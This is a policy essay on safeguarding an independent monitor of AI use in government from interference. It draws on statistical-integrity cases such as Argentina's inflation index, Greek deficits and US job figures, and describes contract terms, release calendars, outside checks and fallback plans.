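When data depend on a contract, the most dangerous clause is one that gives the other party the right to approve the findings. In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, hired Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. She found them equivalent, and a leading medical journal accepted her paper. But the contract barred publication without the company's written consent, and she withdrew the paper in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear. The company argued that the study was flawed. The paper came out in 1997, after patients had spent years paying more for the brand.

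A contract between the example monitor and the software supplier should include these terms:

1. The supplier has no right to approve findings. It may point out factual errors and security risks, and the monitor decides what to change.
2. The supplier has ten working days to comment. If it says nothing in that time, the monitor publishes.
3. The monitor may publish any refusal, delay or cancellation, together with the supplier's reason.
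4. The supplier gives three months' notice before changing the format of its records, and keeps old records for at least two years. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep logs for only six months, which is too short for a monitor that revises its figures a year later.
5. The monitor may keep using the data it has already received after the contract ends.

The two sides may disagree about whether a passage is dangerous, so their contract should name an outside security expert to settle such disputes within five days. The report should state how many passages the monitor removed.

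A supplier that owes the monitor nothing may refuse to sign such an agreement. The monitor will then be tempted to get better data by letting the supplier approve the report before publication. METR accepted this condition for its report on GPT-5, though it disclosed it. Accepting less data is usually the better choice, because readers can allow for a gap they know about but can't allow for a report that is never published.

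### Release dates and early access

A release calendar lists publication dates in advance, so the public can see if a government moves one. Without a calendar, nobody outside would notice if the monitor held a report back for three weeks until after an election. Argentines could see that the government had postponed the new index because INDEC had announced the release date. A calendar also protects the monitor from accusations that it picked a date to hurt the government.

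The main rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe are similar on release dates but differ on who may see a figure before it is published.

| Subject | United States, for main economic figures | United Kingdom | European Statistics Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Agencies publish a schedule for the coming year and explain any change | A 12-month calendar, with exact dates four weeks ahead where practicable | Offices announce dates and times, and explain any departure beforehand |
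| Early access | The president, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | Up to 24 hours for ministers and officials, but none for ONS figures | Limited, justified, controlled and public |
| Changes of method | Advance notice of important changes | Advance notice, with a consistent series over time where possible | Advance notice of major changes |

The US rules on dates and access come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which the White House budget office issued in 1985. The directive as issued also bars executive branch employees from commenting on a figure until an hour after its release. The UK rules on dates and methods come from the 2018 edition of the Code of Practice for Statistics, and those on access come from a 2008 order.

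Ministers reasonably want early access so that they can answer questions when a figure comes out, but it also gives them time to prepare a rebuttal or release other news to distract from the figure, and someone may trade on the information. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before the US jobs report, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. He had received them the evening before, and traders correctly took the tweet as a hint that they were good. The ONS ended early access to its own figures in July 2017, and British ministers have answered questions about inflation and jobs without it ever since.

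The example monitor should likewise give the minister no early access. A comment period could let the department see the figure weeks ahead, so the monitor can send only the descriptive parts for checking, such as the list of offices and the account of how the software works, and withhold the results. The department can still calculate parts of the figure from its own logs, but it does not know what the monitor found on its visits.

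### Changing a method when the software changes

Statistical offices change their methods slowly. Before the US government switched to a redesigned household survey in January 1994, it tested the new questionnaire alongside the old one for 18 months to learn how much the change itself would move the unemployment rate. An AI monitor may have to change its methods within weeks. In an earlier example, the software that summarizes files for officials required a stricter count and a share of 20 percent instead of 35.

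The monitor can handle this by publishing several counts, each stricter than the last. It would list 120,000 signed decisions, 90,000 opened files, 70,000 decisions that officials could have changed and 40,000 in which they also read the original evidence. When new software makes a count misleading, the monitor adds a stricter one and continues all the earlier series. It should announce at least two quarters ahead when the stricter count will become the headline figure, and publish both for a year. Until the switch, the new count can appear as a provisional figure. Only the head should be able to postpone the switch, with published reasons, because otherwise the department could keep asking for more time, as Caputo did.

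The monitor should leave the old figures unscaled and report the 15-point gap between the old and new counts, because the gap is a real loss of human influence. Statisticians often join two series by scaling the older one. The share is 35 percent by the old count and 20 percent by the new one, so scaling would cut a share of 42 percent from three years earlier to 24 percent. That would be wrong, because the summarizing software did not exist then and officials who examined a file read the evidence.

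The monitor will also have to defend its definition of an examined decision, since even lawmakers have not settled on one. A Colorado law lets people ask for "meaningful human review" of some automated decisions. In October 2026, companies and consumer advocates were still asking the state's attorney general what that phrase meant, according to Sheppard, and a federal court had put enforcement on hold. The monitor's founding law should set the principle that an official examined the decision and could have changed it, and leave the tests for this to a published document that the monitor's head can update.

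Revisions need rules too, as the uproar over US payroll figures showed. The monitor can announce in advance that it will revise each figure once in the next quarter's report, and then once a year. It can also publish a range with its first figure, showing how far late logs might move it, so the revision should surprise nobody. In the earlier example, late logs from 40 percent of the caseload moved the figure from 35 to 29 percent. If the late offices have usually had shares between 15 and 35 percent, the range would run from 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 15 = 27 percent up to 35 percent.

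### What to publish and what to keep secret

The monitor should publish the code that turns logs into the final share. The real logs contain personal details, but the monitor can publish invented logs with the code so that anyone can run it and look for mistakes.

Some details would do harm if they came out too soon. If the monitor reported that officials never examine claims below 300 a month, fraudsters would keep their claims below that amount. If the department knew which offices the monitor planned to visit, it could tell officials there to take more care that week. The supplier also has secrets, such as how it built its model, but the monitor rarely needs them. The monitor needs to know what appeared on the official's screen, for how long, and which version of the software produced it.

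A monitor can prove that it made a plan in advance without revealing the plan at the time. It runs the file through a standard program to produce a short string of characters, called a hash, and publishes the hash. Anyone who later receives the file can run the same program and compare the two hashes, which will not match if someone has altered even a single letter. The monitor could publish the hash of its visit plan before the quarter starts and the plan itself when the quarter ends. If the plan has few possible versions, the monitor needs to add random text to the file before hashing it, or the department could identify the plan by hashing every version.

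### A rule set for the example monitor

The following rules would fit on one page, and outsiders could spot most breaches without any inside information.

| Rule | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|
| 1. The department delivers each quarter's logs within 30 days. | On day 31, the monitor's website names the offices whose logs are missing. |
| 2. The monitor publishes every refusal or late delivery within five working days. | A report covers eight regions out of ten, and the list of refusals is empty. |
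| 3. The department and the supplier have ten working days to comment on facts and security, without seeing the results. | The report is late because the supplier is still reading it, or a passage is missing without explanation. |
| 4. The monitor reports at 9:30 on the second Tuesday of March, June, September and December. Only the head can change a date, with published reasons and a new date. | At 9:31 there is no report and no notice. |
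| 5. Nobody outside the monitor sees the results before publication. | The minister criticizes the figure on the radio at 9:15. |
| 6. The monitor publishes its definitions and code with each report. | The report uses a new category that the published code does not calculate. |
| 7. The monitor publishes a hash and an opening date for anything it keeps secret for a time. | The opening date passes, or the file does not match its hash. |
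| 8. The monitor announces a new headline method two quarters ahead and publishes the old and new figures side by side for a year. | The share jumps from 35 to 50 percent, and a footnote mentions a new definition. |
| 9. The monitor revises figures only on announced dates, and explains each change. Corrections of errors come at once, with a notice. | Last spring's figure is different today, and no notice explains why. |

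Rule 5 is the hardest to enforce, because a minister who gets the figure early and says nothing leaves no trace. The monitor can reduce the risk by limiting the number of staff who see the final figure and recording who opened the file. A breach of rule 4 may be innocent, since servers sometimes fail, so the monitor should publish the cause each time. If the failures recur in quarters when the share has fallen, the public has reason to suspect interference.

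## Checking the figures from outside

A monitor can follow all nine rules and still publish a false share, because none of the rules tests whether the department's logs are true. Outsiders can test this by measuring the same thing independently, looking for unnatural patterns in the published numbers, or comparing the figures with physical traces of the activity. Researchers have used all three to check government figures, and independent measurement has been by far the most convincing.

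### Measuring the same prices twice

A parallel measure is someone else's estimate of an officially reported quantity, made from other data. Cavallo built one for prices in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Each day his software saved the price of every product on a supermarket's website, about 20,000 per shop. It could find the prices because web pages mark them with the same hidden label every day. He averaged the price changes much as a statistical office would, and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

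A gap between supermarket inflation and official inflation in Argentina alone would have proved little, because supermarkets may raise prices faster than other shops. The other four countries showed how large a gap to expect where nobody had taken over the statistical office.

| Country | Official inflation, % a year | Online inflation, % a year | Correlation of annual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.19 | 3.00 | 0.97 |
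| Colombia | 3.73 | 4.88 | 0.89 |
| Brazil | 5.91 | 4.72 | 0.09 |
| Venezuela | 29.38 | 27.43 | −0.08 |
| Argentina | 8.38 | 20.14 | 0.84 |

In the four comparison countries, online and official inflation differed by at most 2 percentage points, and the online rate was lower in three of them. Cavallo calls the averages nearly identical, but that overstates the match in Colombia, where online inflation was almost a third higher. In Argentina the difference was nearly 12 points.

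The last column shows how closely the online and official inflation rates rose and fell together, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 not at all. They did not move together in Brazil, partly because the supermarket there raised many prices at once every few months. Argentina's official rate was far lower than the online rate, but the two still rose and fell together. If the Argentine supermarket's prices had not represented the whole country's, the timing of the two rates should have differed first, as it did in Brazil. Cavallo could nearly reproduce Argentina's official index by dividing each day's online inflation by three. He suspected that someone changed the total at the end of the calculation, when only a handful of people see it.

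He also tested several innocent explanations:

- The supermarket might be unusual. A second one, which sold only online and to richer customers, also had much higher inflation than the official index.
- The official index might use controlled prices. The software found 597 products with a government-agreed price at some point, but shops raised those prices quickly when each agreement ended. Over the whole period, they rose about as fast as other prices.
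- The method might differ. Cavallo copied the official basket of 45 basic foods, whose cost rose by 91 percent online and by 31 percent officially. In March 2008, when farmers on strike blocked roads and food ran short, the online cost jumped and the official one barely moved.
- The official sample might happen to contain cheap goods. Cavallo picked the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow category, which nobody could have done in advance. The resulting rate was still often twice the official one.

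The last test is the strongest because it covers samples an office could have chosen honestly or dishonestly. If even the most favorable selection of real prices gives twice the official rate, the choice of products cannot explain the gap.

An index from one supermarket in one city still misses a lot. Its categories made up 48.5 percent of the Argentine consumer price index and left out rent, electricity and bus fares. It would have been of little use in the 2026 dispute, which was about how much weight to give rent and public services. It also used the official weights, so it would have included any that were out of date.

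Surveys of the public offer a rougher check. Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, plots the official index beside a survey of perceived inflation by Di Tella University in Buenos Aires. Surveys of expected inflation reached 30 percent by the end of 2007, when the official rate was below 10 percent. The 30 percent figure was probably too high, but like the online prices, it indicated that inflation was above the official rate.

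The government was fining economists for publishing their own estimates, but it could not interfere with price-collecting software run from abroad. However, nobody was obliged to keep the software running, and the project's website, Inflación Verdadera, stopped publishing an Argentine index in February 2018, eight years before the government postponed the new official one. An AI monitor that relies on an outside group's parallel measure should help pay for it, through a body that has no say in the results.

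### Watching the US job figures

Payroll companies such as ADP publish monthly estimates of private employment in the United States, based on their clients' records. Those clients are not a random sample of firms, and the estimates leave out government workers. Nearly half of the revision that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal came from government employers, so nobody could have checked that part against private payroll data. Economists generally agree that private data cannot replace the bureau's, according to Straight Arrow News, a US news site.

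The unemployment insurance records behind the benchmark revision are a better check, because the states collect them. If the bureau added 50,000 invented jobs to its estimate every month, the estimate would be 600,000 too high after a year, and the benchmark revision would remove the excess. But the revision would not show that the error was deliberate, since the final revision for the year to March 2024 was almost exactly that size and nobody has shown any tampering.

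Some former officials are looking for more direct signs. In the spring of 2026 Erica Groshen, the former commissioner, told Straight Arrow News that a group of former agency staff and experienced users was "watching the data like a hawk". The group was in contact with people still inside the bureau. John Sabelhaus, who used to help run the Federal Reserve Board's research division, said he was part of the group, and Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, said he was watching too. None of the three had found evidence of manipulation.

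Outsiders can compare each release with earlier ones and with other series. They can notice an unexplained change of method, and would hear if staff resigned in protest. Kathy Utgoff, commissioner under George W. Bush, said the staff would revolt if anyone tampered with the data. But outsiders cannot read the confidential survey answers, so they depend heavily on what the staff tell them. Argentines also learned about the takeover of their statistical office from its employees. This protection would weaken if the government could easily dismiss employees who speak out, which is one reason Groshen worries about their civil service status.

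Sabelhaus also fears that inconvenient data will just disappear. The watchers would notice that at once, but they could not produce the missing figures.

Experts may also fail to reassure the public. Former commissioners rejected Trump's charge, but the American Statistical Association found that the share of adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57 percent in June to 52 percent in September. Some of those who lost trust may have believed Trump, and others may have feared what he would do to the bureau.

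### Suspicious digits

Many collections of numbers contain far more that begin with 1 than with 9. Under Benford's law, the share that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or 30.1 percent for 1, 17.6 percent for 2 and 12.5 percent for 3, falling to 4.6 percent for 9.

Steady growth is one reason figures such as GDP can follow Benford's law. An economy that grows by 7 percent a year takes about ten years to get from 1 billion to 2 billion, but only a year and a half to get from 9 billion to 10 billion. It takes 34 years to grow tenfold, and its GDP begins with a 1 for 30 percent of that time. Harford (2011) points out in *Look out for No. 1* that the currency makes no difference, because the law still holds when every number is multiplied by the same amount.

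People who invent or adjust numbers often disturb this pattern. In Harford's example, a manager who needs receipts for expenses above £20 files many claims for £18 and £19, so too many of the numbers begin with 1. Auditors use such tests to find accounts to examine more closely.

Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, tested the figures that governments send to Eurostat against Benford's law. According to Muller (2011), in *How Benford's law could have prevented the Greek disaster*, they used about 130 values per country for each of eleven years, including government debt, cash reserves and the pensions of retired civil servants. Among the euro countries, Greece's numbers were furthest from Benford's law. They were especially odd in 2000, the year before Greece joined the euro.

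An invented example shows what such a test can pick up. Of 130 figures, about 39 should begin with 1 and about 6 with 9. Suppose officials shave ten figures that are just above a round number, so that 10.3 million becomes 9.8 million. Now 29 figures begin with 1 and 16 with 9. A common test squares the difference between the actual and the expected count for each digit, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results:

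10² / 39.1 + 10² / 5.9 = about 19.4

Chance alone pushes this total above 15.5 only 5 percent of the time, so the test flags the country. If the officials had shaved five of the figures, the total would have been 4.8 and the test would not have flagged it. Greece's main omission for 2000 was military spending. Leaving it out could have distorted the deficit badly while changing only a few numbers in the tables.

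False alarms are as big a problem as missed cases. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a test of 27 honest countries over eleven years would flag about 15 of the 297 results. Harford reports that Belgium, Latvia and Romania also had abnormal data, but nobody has uncovered misreporting on the Greek scale in any of them. *Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality*, an IMF working paper from 2009, compared digit tests with the IMF's own ratings of countries' data. It concluded that a failed test is not a reliable sign of poor statistics, because a sharp structural change in the data can also cause a failure. In *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, Diekmann and Jann (2010) doubt that the law can distinguish manipulated estimates from honest ones at all.

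More data can make false alarms more likely. Suppose 31.1 percent of an honest country's figures begin with 1, instead of the 30.1 percent that Benford's law predicts. That deviation is a quarter of a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) in a sample of 130, too small to notice, but nearly seven standard errors in a sample of 100,000. In *Digit Analysis Using Benford's Law*, Fonseca (2016) tested Eurostat's deficit and debt tables for 1999 to 2015 and found that standard tests often rejected data that were acceptable under Bayesian methods, which weigh the evidence both for and against the law.

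A careful fraudster can also pass a digit test. Harford notes that the monthly returns of Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, were compatible with Benford's law. Cavallo's finding suggests a simpler way to pass. If Argentine officials did divide inflation by three, a digit test would have missed it, because dividing every number by three leaves the Benford pattern intact.

Muller thought a digit test could have given early warning about Greece, and in 2000 it might have. But from 2004 Eurostat was already sending more missions to Greece than to any other country, so a test would only have flagged a country it was already watching closely. The 2011 study also came out after the scandal.

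Customs authorities are better placed to use digit tests, since they have huge numbers of declarations and can inspect the suspicious ones. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) describes a web tool for finding anomalies in customs data, and the European Commission's research center has studied the method with some national customs services. A tax change can make the test more informative, as in a Turkish study published by the Economic Research Forum. In October 2011 Turkey raised a tax on imports bought with foreign credit from 3 to 6 percent. The researchers could check whether the digits moved further from Benford's law afterward for the goods that depended most on such credit. They compared these with goods that had little exposure to the tax, so a quirk common to all Turkish imports would not have misled them.

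The example monitor publishes one percentage each quarter, which is far too few numbers to test with Benford's law, but it could check the logs behind that figure for odd patterns. If officials really read the files, the time they spend on each should vary widely. If they opened a large number of files for exactly ten seconds each, that would suggest someone had told them to.

### Growth and light seen from space

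Satellites record how much light each part of the earth gives off at night, and busier economies generally shine more brightly. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. He estimated the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1 percent. If every government reported honestly, this percentage should be the same in democracies and autocracies. He found that it was larger in autocracies, even after he accounted for many other differences between countries.

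Luis Martínez's "How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?" (2022) concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. If an economy grew by 4 percent a year, its government would report 5.4 percent. After ten years, reported total growth would be 69 percent instead of 48, and reported GDP would be 14 percent too high.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an April 2018 draft of the study, Martinez considered whether the pattern might come from other differences between autocracies and democracies, such as more dependence on mining, which could affect light, or weaker statistical offices. Economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification did not explain it. The difference was also larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. A weak statistical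 office would make mistakes every year, not mainly when the government had a reason to exaggerate.

His approach also avoids a problem in the study by Briviba and colleagues. He compares changes in light and GDP instead of their levels, so it matters less that farming countries are dim.

Governments cannot easily fake night lights, as the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study points out, and in autocracies little else restrains them from misreporting. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census after the results displeased it. Democracies may exaggerate too. A working paper by Ho Fai Chan and colleagues also used night lights and found that an overstatement of growth by about 1 percent preceded a 0.5 percent rise in support for the incumbent. Martinez's 35 percent estimate compares autocracies with democracies, so it is too low if democracies also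 inflate their figures.

The 35 percent is an average over many countries, so it does not show that a given government lied in a given year. A country's lights can also change because it extends its power grid or replaces its street lamps. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that countries might improve their reporting if observers routinely corrected GDP with satellite data. That could work for growth over a decade, but satellites could not have detected Greece's unrecorded military spending.

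### A gap test for the example monitor

Suppose that, some years from now, the welfare department has hired more officials and the monitor reports that they properly examined 60 percent of benefit decisions. A university also measures this share, with help from the officials' union. Each quarter, the university picks 1,000 decisions at random and asks the officials who handled them, in confidence, whether they examined the case and could have changed the outcome.

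| Quarter | Monitor's figure | University survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| Summer | 59% | 46% | 13 points |

The spring gap of 3 points isn't alarming, because the union may want a low figure or officials may be stricter with themselves than the monitor is. If that bias stays the same, it cancels out when the university measures the change in the gap. The gap has widened by 10 points, and the question is whether chance could explain the increase.

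1. The monitor's figure has a standard error of 0.5 points, because its staff check the logs against a sample of about 9,600 cases.
2. The survey's standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, and almost the same in summer.
3. The gap in each quarter combines both errors: √(0.5² + 1.6²) = about 1.65 points.
4. The change in the gap combines the errors of two quarters: √(1.65² + 1.65²) = about 2.3 points.
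5. The gap widened by 10 points, and 10 / 2.3 is about 4.3 standard errors.

A change that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons, assuming the 1,000 answers are independent. If each official answers for ten cases and treats them all alike, the survey contains much less information. With half the information, the change would still be about 3.1 standard errors from zero.

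One comparison is easy to interpret, but the university will probably also check each of the ten regions every quarter, which makes 40 comparisons a year. By chance alone, the difference will exceed two standard errors in 4.6 percent of comparisons and three in 0.27 percent. Even without tampering, 40 independent comparisons will therefore produce about 40 × 0.046 = 1.8 alarms a year at two standard errors, and about 0.1 at three. With the lower threshold, the university would wrongly accuse the department nearly twice a year, and people would stop taking its accusations seriously before it made a correct one.

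The test misses more real cases at the higher threshold. If tampering widened the national gap by 5 points, the test would raise an alarm about 56 percent of the time at two standard errors but only about 20 percent at three. Splitting the survey between regions weakens the test even more. With 100 answers and a tenth of the monitor's checks in each region, a 10-point change in one region is only about 1.4 standard errors.

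If the gap changes by two standard errors, the university can collect more data without announcing it, and if the gap changes by three, it can publish an alarm. It can also halve the standard error by waiting to compare the average gap over four quarters with the average over the previous four. A 5-point change is then again about 4.3 standard errors from zero.

### When a real gap is innocent

A gap that chance can't explain may still come from different definitions. Suppose the department introduced its summarizing software in the summer. Officials still open the same files as before, and the monitor still counts those cases as examined. But when the university asks officials whether they examined the case, many say no, because they read only the summary. Nobody has altered a log, and each figure is correct under its own definition of "examined".

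Cavallo faced the same problem, and ruled out differences of method by copying the official basket. The university and the monitor can go further by comparing their records for the same cases. If the monitor looks up the 1,000 summer decisions in its own data, the result might look like this:

| | Survey: examined | Survey: not examined |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor: examined | 450 | 140 |
| Monitor: not examined | 10 | 400 |

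The monitor counted 140 cases that the officials did not, and the officials counted 10 that the monitor did not. The difference of 130 cases accounts for the whole 13-point gap. If 120 of the 140 come from offices that had just received the new software, the definition is the likely cause, and the monitor should publish a stricter count beside the old one. If those 120 instead come from two regions without the software, where officials opened each file for ten seconds, according to the logs, someone has probably been gaming the logs. The university must share only case numbers, not officials' names, because a manager who could identify the officials in those 140 cases could punish them for answering honestly.

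### Which AI figures can have a parallel measure

Outsiders can easily check official price figures because shops have to show their prices to customers. An AI monitor's figures are harder to check because much of what it wants to know happens inside one organization, and sometimes only that organization has any record of it.

| Quantity | Possible parallel measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
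| Jobs in occupations that AI may replace | Tax or payroll records against employer surveys | Records show the change but not its cause |
| Use of AI at work | Surveys of workers against developers' usage data | Each developer sees only its own users |
| Human examination of benefit decisions | Survey of officials against computer logs | Officials may fear to answer frankly |
| Share of popular content that people made | Independent samples against platforms' labels | Software that detects AI content makes mistakes |
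| Amount of computing for AI | Electricity use against company accounts | Says nothing about who makes decisions |
| AI's share of a developer's own research | None without access to the company | The company holds all the records |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Outside tests, if the developer allows them | The developer can refuse |

The biggest gap that a government could fill is in data on the use of AI at work. Sabelhaus called it "a huge missing piece of information" and said the Bureau of Labor Statistics could collect it in its surveys if it had the money. He said Anthropic, Microsoft and other AI companies want the government to collect it, because only federal agencies are equipped to. A government survey would also give outsiders something to compare with the companies' own indices.

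Data centers are AI's closest equivalent to night lights, since they use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But a welfare department would use almost the same amount of electricity whether software made every decision or an official stayed in charge of each one.

A monitor could also create its own trace by adding 400 test files to the department's caseload each quarter. Each file would contain a contradiction that a person would notice but the software doesn't check, such as a landlord's letter about a different address. Suppose officials catch nine in ten of the contradictions in files they examine. They would then catch about 212 of the 400 if they examine 59 percent of files, and about 166 if they examine 46 percent. The standard error is about 10 files, so one quarter's test would show which figure was closer to the truth.

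The law would have to allow these test claims, since a false benefit claim is normally fraud, and the monitor would have to withdraw each file before the department paid anything. Officials will resent being tested, with some reason, so the monitor should report only totals. It would have to keep the list of files secret until the quarter ended, but could publish a hash of the list in advance, as it does for its visits.

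## Preparing for an attack: outside enforcement and fallback arrangements

By 2008 private estimates had exposed Argentina's false inflation figures, but the government went on publishing them until 2015. A monitor of AI may likewise catch someone tampering with its data and find that nobody acts on it. Outside bodies have tried censure, fines and public campaigns, and a monitor should know in advance how much to expect from each.

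### The IMF's censure of Argentina

Members of the IMF must supply it with economic data. Since 2004 its rules have treated inaccurate data as a breach of that duty, as Reichmann and Monasterski (2016) explain in *Inadequate Statistics and Faulty Analysis*, a paper for the IMF's evaluation office.

The IMF's executive board found Argentina in breach on 13 July 2011, more than four years after the takeover of INDEC, but did not mention the breach in its public statement that day (IMF 2011). It welcomed Argentina's promise to cooperate and said it would meet again within 180 days. In February 2012 it regretted that the price index had not improved (IMF 2012), and in September it issued a formal statement of concern.

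On 1 February 2013 the IMF's board censured Argentina, the first member it had ever censured, and gave it until 29 September to correct its inflation and GDP figures (IMF 2013). Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method* reports that the economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained of a "double standard" but promised a new method by the end of the year. If Argentina failed to comply, the IMF could declare it ineligible for loans and suspend its voting rights, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013).

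The IMF did neither. In December 2013 its board noted that Argentina had not adopted the measures and set new deadlines running to February 2015 (IMF 2013). Argentina's new price index of January 2014 also soon diverged from private estimates.

Argentina repaired its statistics under Mauricio Macri, who had made this a key election promise, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina's improved inflation data passes IMF test*. The IMF's board accepted the country's GDP figures in August 2016 and its price index on 9 November, when it lifted the censure (IMF, 2016). This was more than five years after the first finding of a breach.

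The censure probably helped Macri's government by giving it a list of corrections to make and an outside body to certify them. It had much less effect on the government that had falsified the figures. That government had little to lose, because Argentina owed the IMF no money at the time and had not held the regular review of its economy with IMF staff since 2006. Argentines also learned little from the censure, since they were already correcting for the bias in the official index.

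### Senegal and the power of a lender

The IMF has more influence over a country that needs its money. In 2024 Senegal's newly elected government accused its predecessor of hiding debts. The IMF put the 2023 budget deficit at 12.3 percent of GDP instead of the reported 4.9, and suspended a $1.8 billion loan program, according to Africanews' *Senegal and IMF agree new $2.2 billion loan programme* (2026). Reuters' *Senegal's Washington trip leaves investors uneasy* (2026) estimates the hidden debts at $13 billion, in an economy of $40 billion.

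On 1 September 2026 IMF staff and Senegal's government agreed on a new program, on condition that Senegal correct the misreporting. The IMF board had still not approved it by 12 November. Senegal also had to complete its budget framework, and its parliament had just rejected the revised budget, according to The Rio Times' *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (2026).

The suspension gave Senegal a strong reason to put its accounts in order. But it hurt the government that had disclosed the debts, while the officials accused of hiding them had already left office. The IMF can reduce this harm by granting a waiver, which would spare Senegal from repaying the earlier loan. Reichmann and Monasterski count 62 cases of misreporting by borrowers from 2000 to March 2015. The IMF waived 38 and treated 11 as trivial. Only 13 led to corrective action, usually early repayment. Leniency makes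 sense when a government admits that it or its predecessor misreported, because punishing disclosure would encourage silence, but it is harder to defend when someone else uncovers the false figures.

### Fines for false deficit figures

The EU gained the power to fine euro countries for misreporting their deficit or debt in December 2011, too late to fine Greece. The European Commission investigates, hears the government's side and recommends an amount. The Council, made up of member governments, then decides. The Commission starts from 5 percent of the misreported sum and adjusts it for factors such as intent and cooperation, but the fine cannot exceed 0.2 percent of the country's GDP.

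Spain received the first fine in July 2015 (Council of the European Union, 2015) and Austria the second (ANSA, *EU*, 2018). These appear to be the only two so far. The table draws on EU Monitor's *Decision 2015/1289* (2015) for Spain and the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018) for Austria.

| | Spain, 2015 | Austria, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figures left out | Health spending in the region of Valencia | Financial transactions in the province of Salzburg |
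| Correction | €1,893 million of spending | €1,192 million of debt |
| Starting amount (5 percent) | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
| Fine as a share of the correction | 1.0 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Time from investigation to fine | 12 months | 25 months |

Spain asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul its fine, and lost in 2017.

Fines of this size may not deter a government with a lot to gain. The hypothetical country in the Greek example left 3 billion of unpaid hospital bills out of its deficit. At the rate Spain paid, that country's fine would be 30 million. If the lower reported deficit let it borrow 20 billion at an interest rate 0.25 percentage points lower, it would save 50 million a year.

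Both fines were for serious negligence in regional government, so nobody knows how the Council would treat a national government that misreported on purpose. Its members would be judging a fellow member government. The Council's power to fine also covers only deficit and debt figures, so an EU government that manipulated its inflation index, as Argentina did, would not face this fine.

In the Austrian decision, the Council also counted a delay by the national statistics office against the country. The office had known since at least 6 December 2012 that Salzburg might have misrepresented its accounts, but did not tell Eurostat until 10 October 2013. The Council gave more weight to the complexity of the case and Austria's cooperation.

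### What Georgiou's supporters achieved

In a letter early in 2018, 46 organizations and more than 1,100 people, including nine Nobel laureates, asked the Greek authorities to drop the prosecutions of Georgiou and his colleagues, clear them of past convictions and apologize, according to the American Statistical Association (2018). In May, news came that the Supreme Court would annul Georgiou's latest acquittal. The court upheld his conviction for breach of duty the same year.

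Andreas Georgiou's supporters continued their campaign, demonstrating outside the Greek embassy in Washington in two consecutive months, according to Amstat News' *March Brings Welcome News for Andreas Georgiou*. The US State Department mentioned his case four years in a row under the heading "Denial of a Fair Public Trial". Xafa writes that the EU and the IMF repeatedly called on Greek governments to back Georgiou in public, and that all of them declined to comment on a case before the courts.

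A March 2023 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights gave Greek judges a legal reason to reopen the case. The ISI and Wasserstein (2025), the head of the American Statistical Association, linked the reopening to that ruling when they called for an acquittal in August 2025. The conviction was overturned a year later.

The campaign may still have had an indirect effect. The Greek government withdrew its challenge to the ruling after about a month, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023). The publicity could have played a part, but there is no similar case without a campaign to compare it with. Supporters also raised money for his legal costs, which matters when proceedings last fifteen years. The head of a monitor can reasonably hope for money and expert testimony from colleagues abroad, but should not count on this support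 to change a verdict.

### Resign, stay, report or publish elsewhere

Staff under pressure can resign in public. When Munir Sheikh left Statistics Canada in 2010, Canadians learned that he rejected the minister's account, but the voluntary survey went ahead. Marco Lavagna gave no reason for leaving INDEC in February 2026, and the economy minister gave one within hours. A resignation therefore needs to come with a statement of what happened. Even then, an official can resign only once, and the government chooses the replacement.

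When staff stay, the agency keeps their skills. The career staff of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics kept calculating the job figures after McEntarfer's dismissal, and nobody has shown any tampering since. But staff who stay to protect the figures can look the same as staff who have given in, and may gradually give in themselves. They could agree in advance on a limit, such as refusing to sign a figure they believe to be false.

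INDEC's employees alerted the public within weeks, but suffered wage cuts and, in some cases, physical attacks as a result. Whistleblowers also have to protect confidential records. An official at the example monitor who leaks benefit files betrays the claimants. A copy of the minister's email ordering a change of method is better evidence and harms nobody else.

Publishing through another body works if the data are available outside the agency. Graciela Bevacqua could rebuild the Argentine price index after the government fired her because shops display their prices, but she could not have rebuilt a statistic that depends on benefit files. Publishing inside the country also risks fines, as it did in Argentina.

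A monitor's staff should stay as long as they can do honest work, and keep a written record of every instruction. If someone orders them to change a finding, they should report the order. If they can't stop the change, they should resign, give their reasons, and help someone else continue the work. The law that creates the monitor should specify who receives such reports, for example a parliamentary committee, and protect those who make them.

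### A fallback plan for the example monitor

Suppose the government dismisses the head of the example monitor on the Friday before a release and locks the staff out of their servers on Monday. What the public hears next depends on arrangements the monitor has to make long before. The monitor and the costs below are invented.

The monitor should have a rule that the head speaks for it, then the deputy if the head can't, then a named person at a partner institution abroad. If the head is dismissed on a Friday evening, the deputy can confirm it without asking anyone. The rule should also allow the head to contradict a minister who misstates the monitor's findings or advice, which Sheikh could not do. It costs almost nothing, but a head who sides with the government could use it to silence everyone else, so it must exempt staff who report interference.

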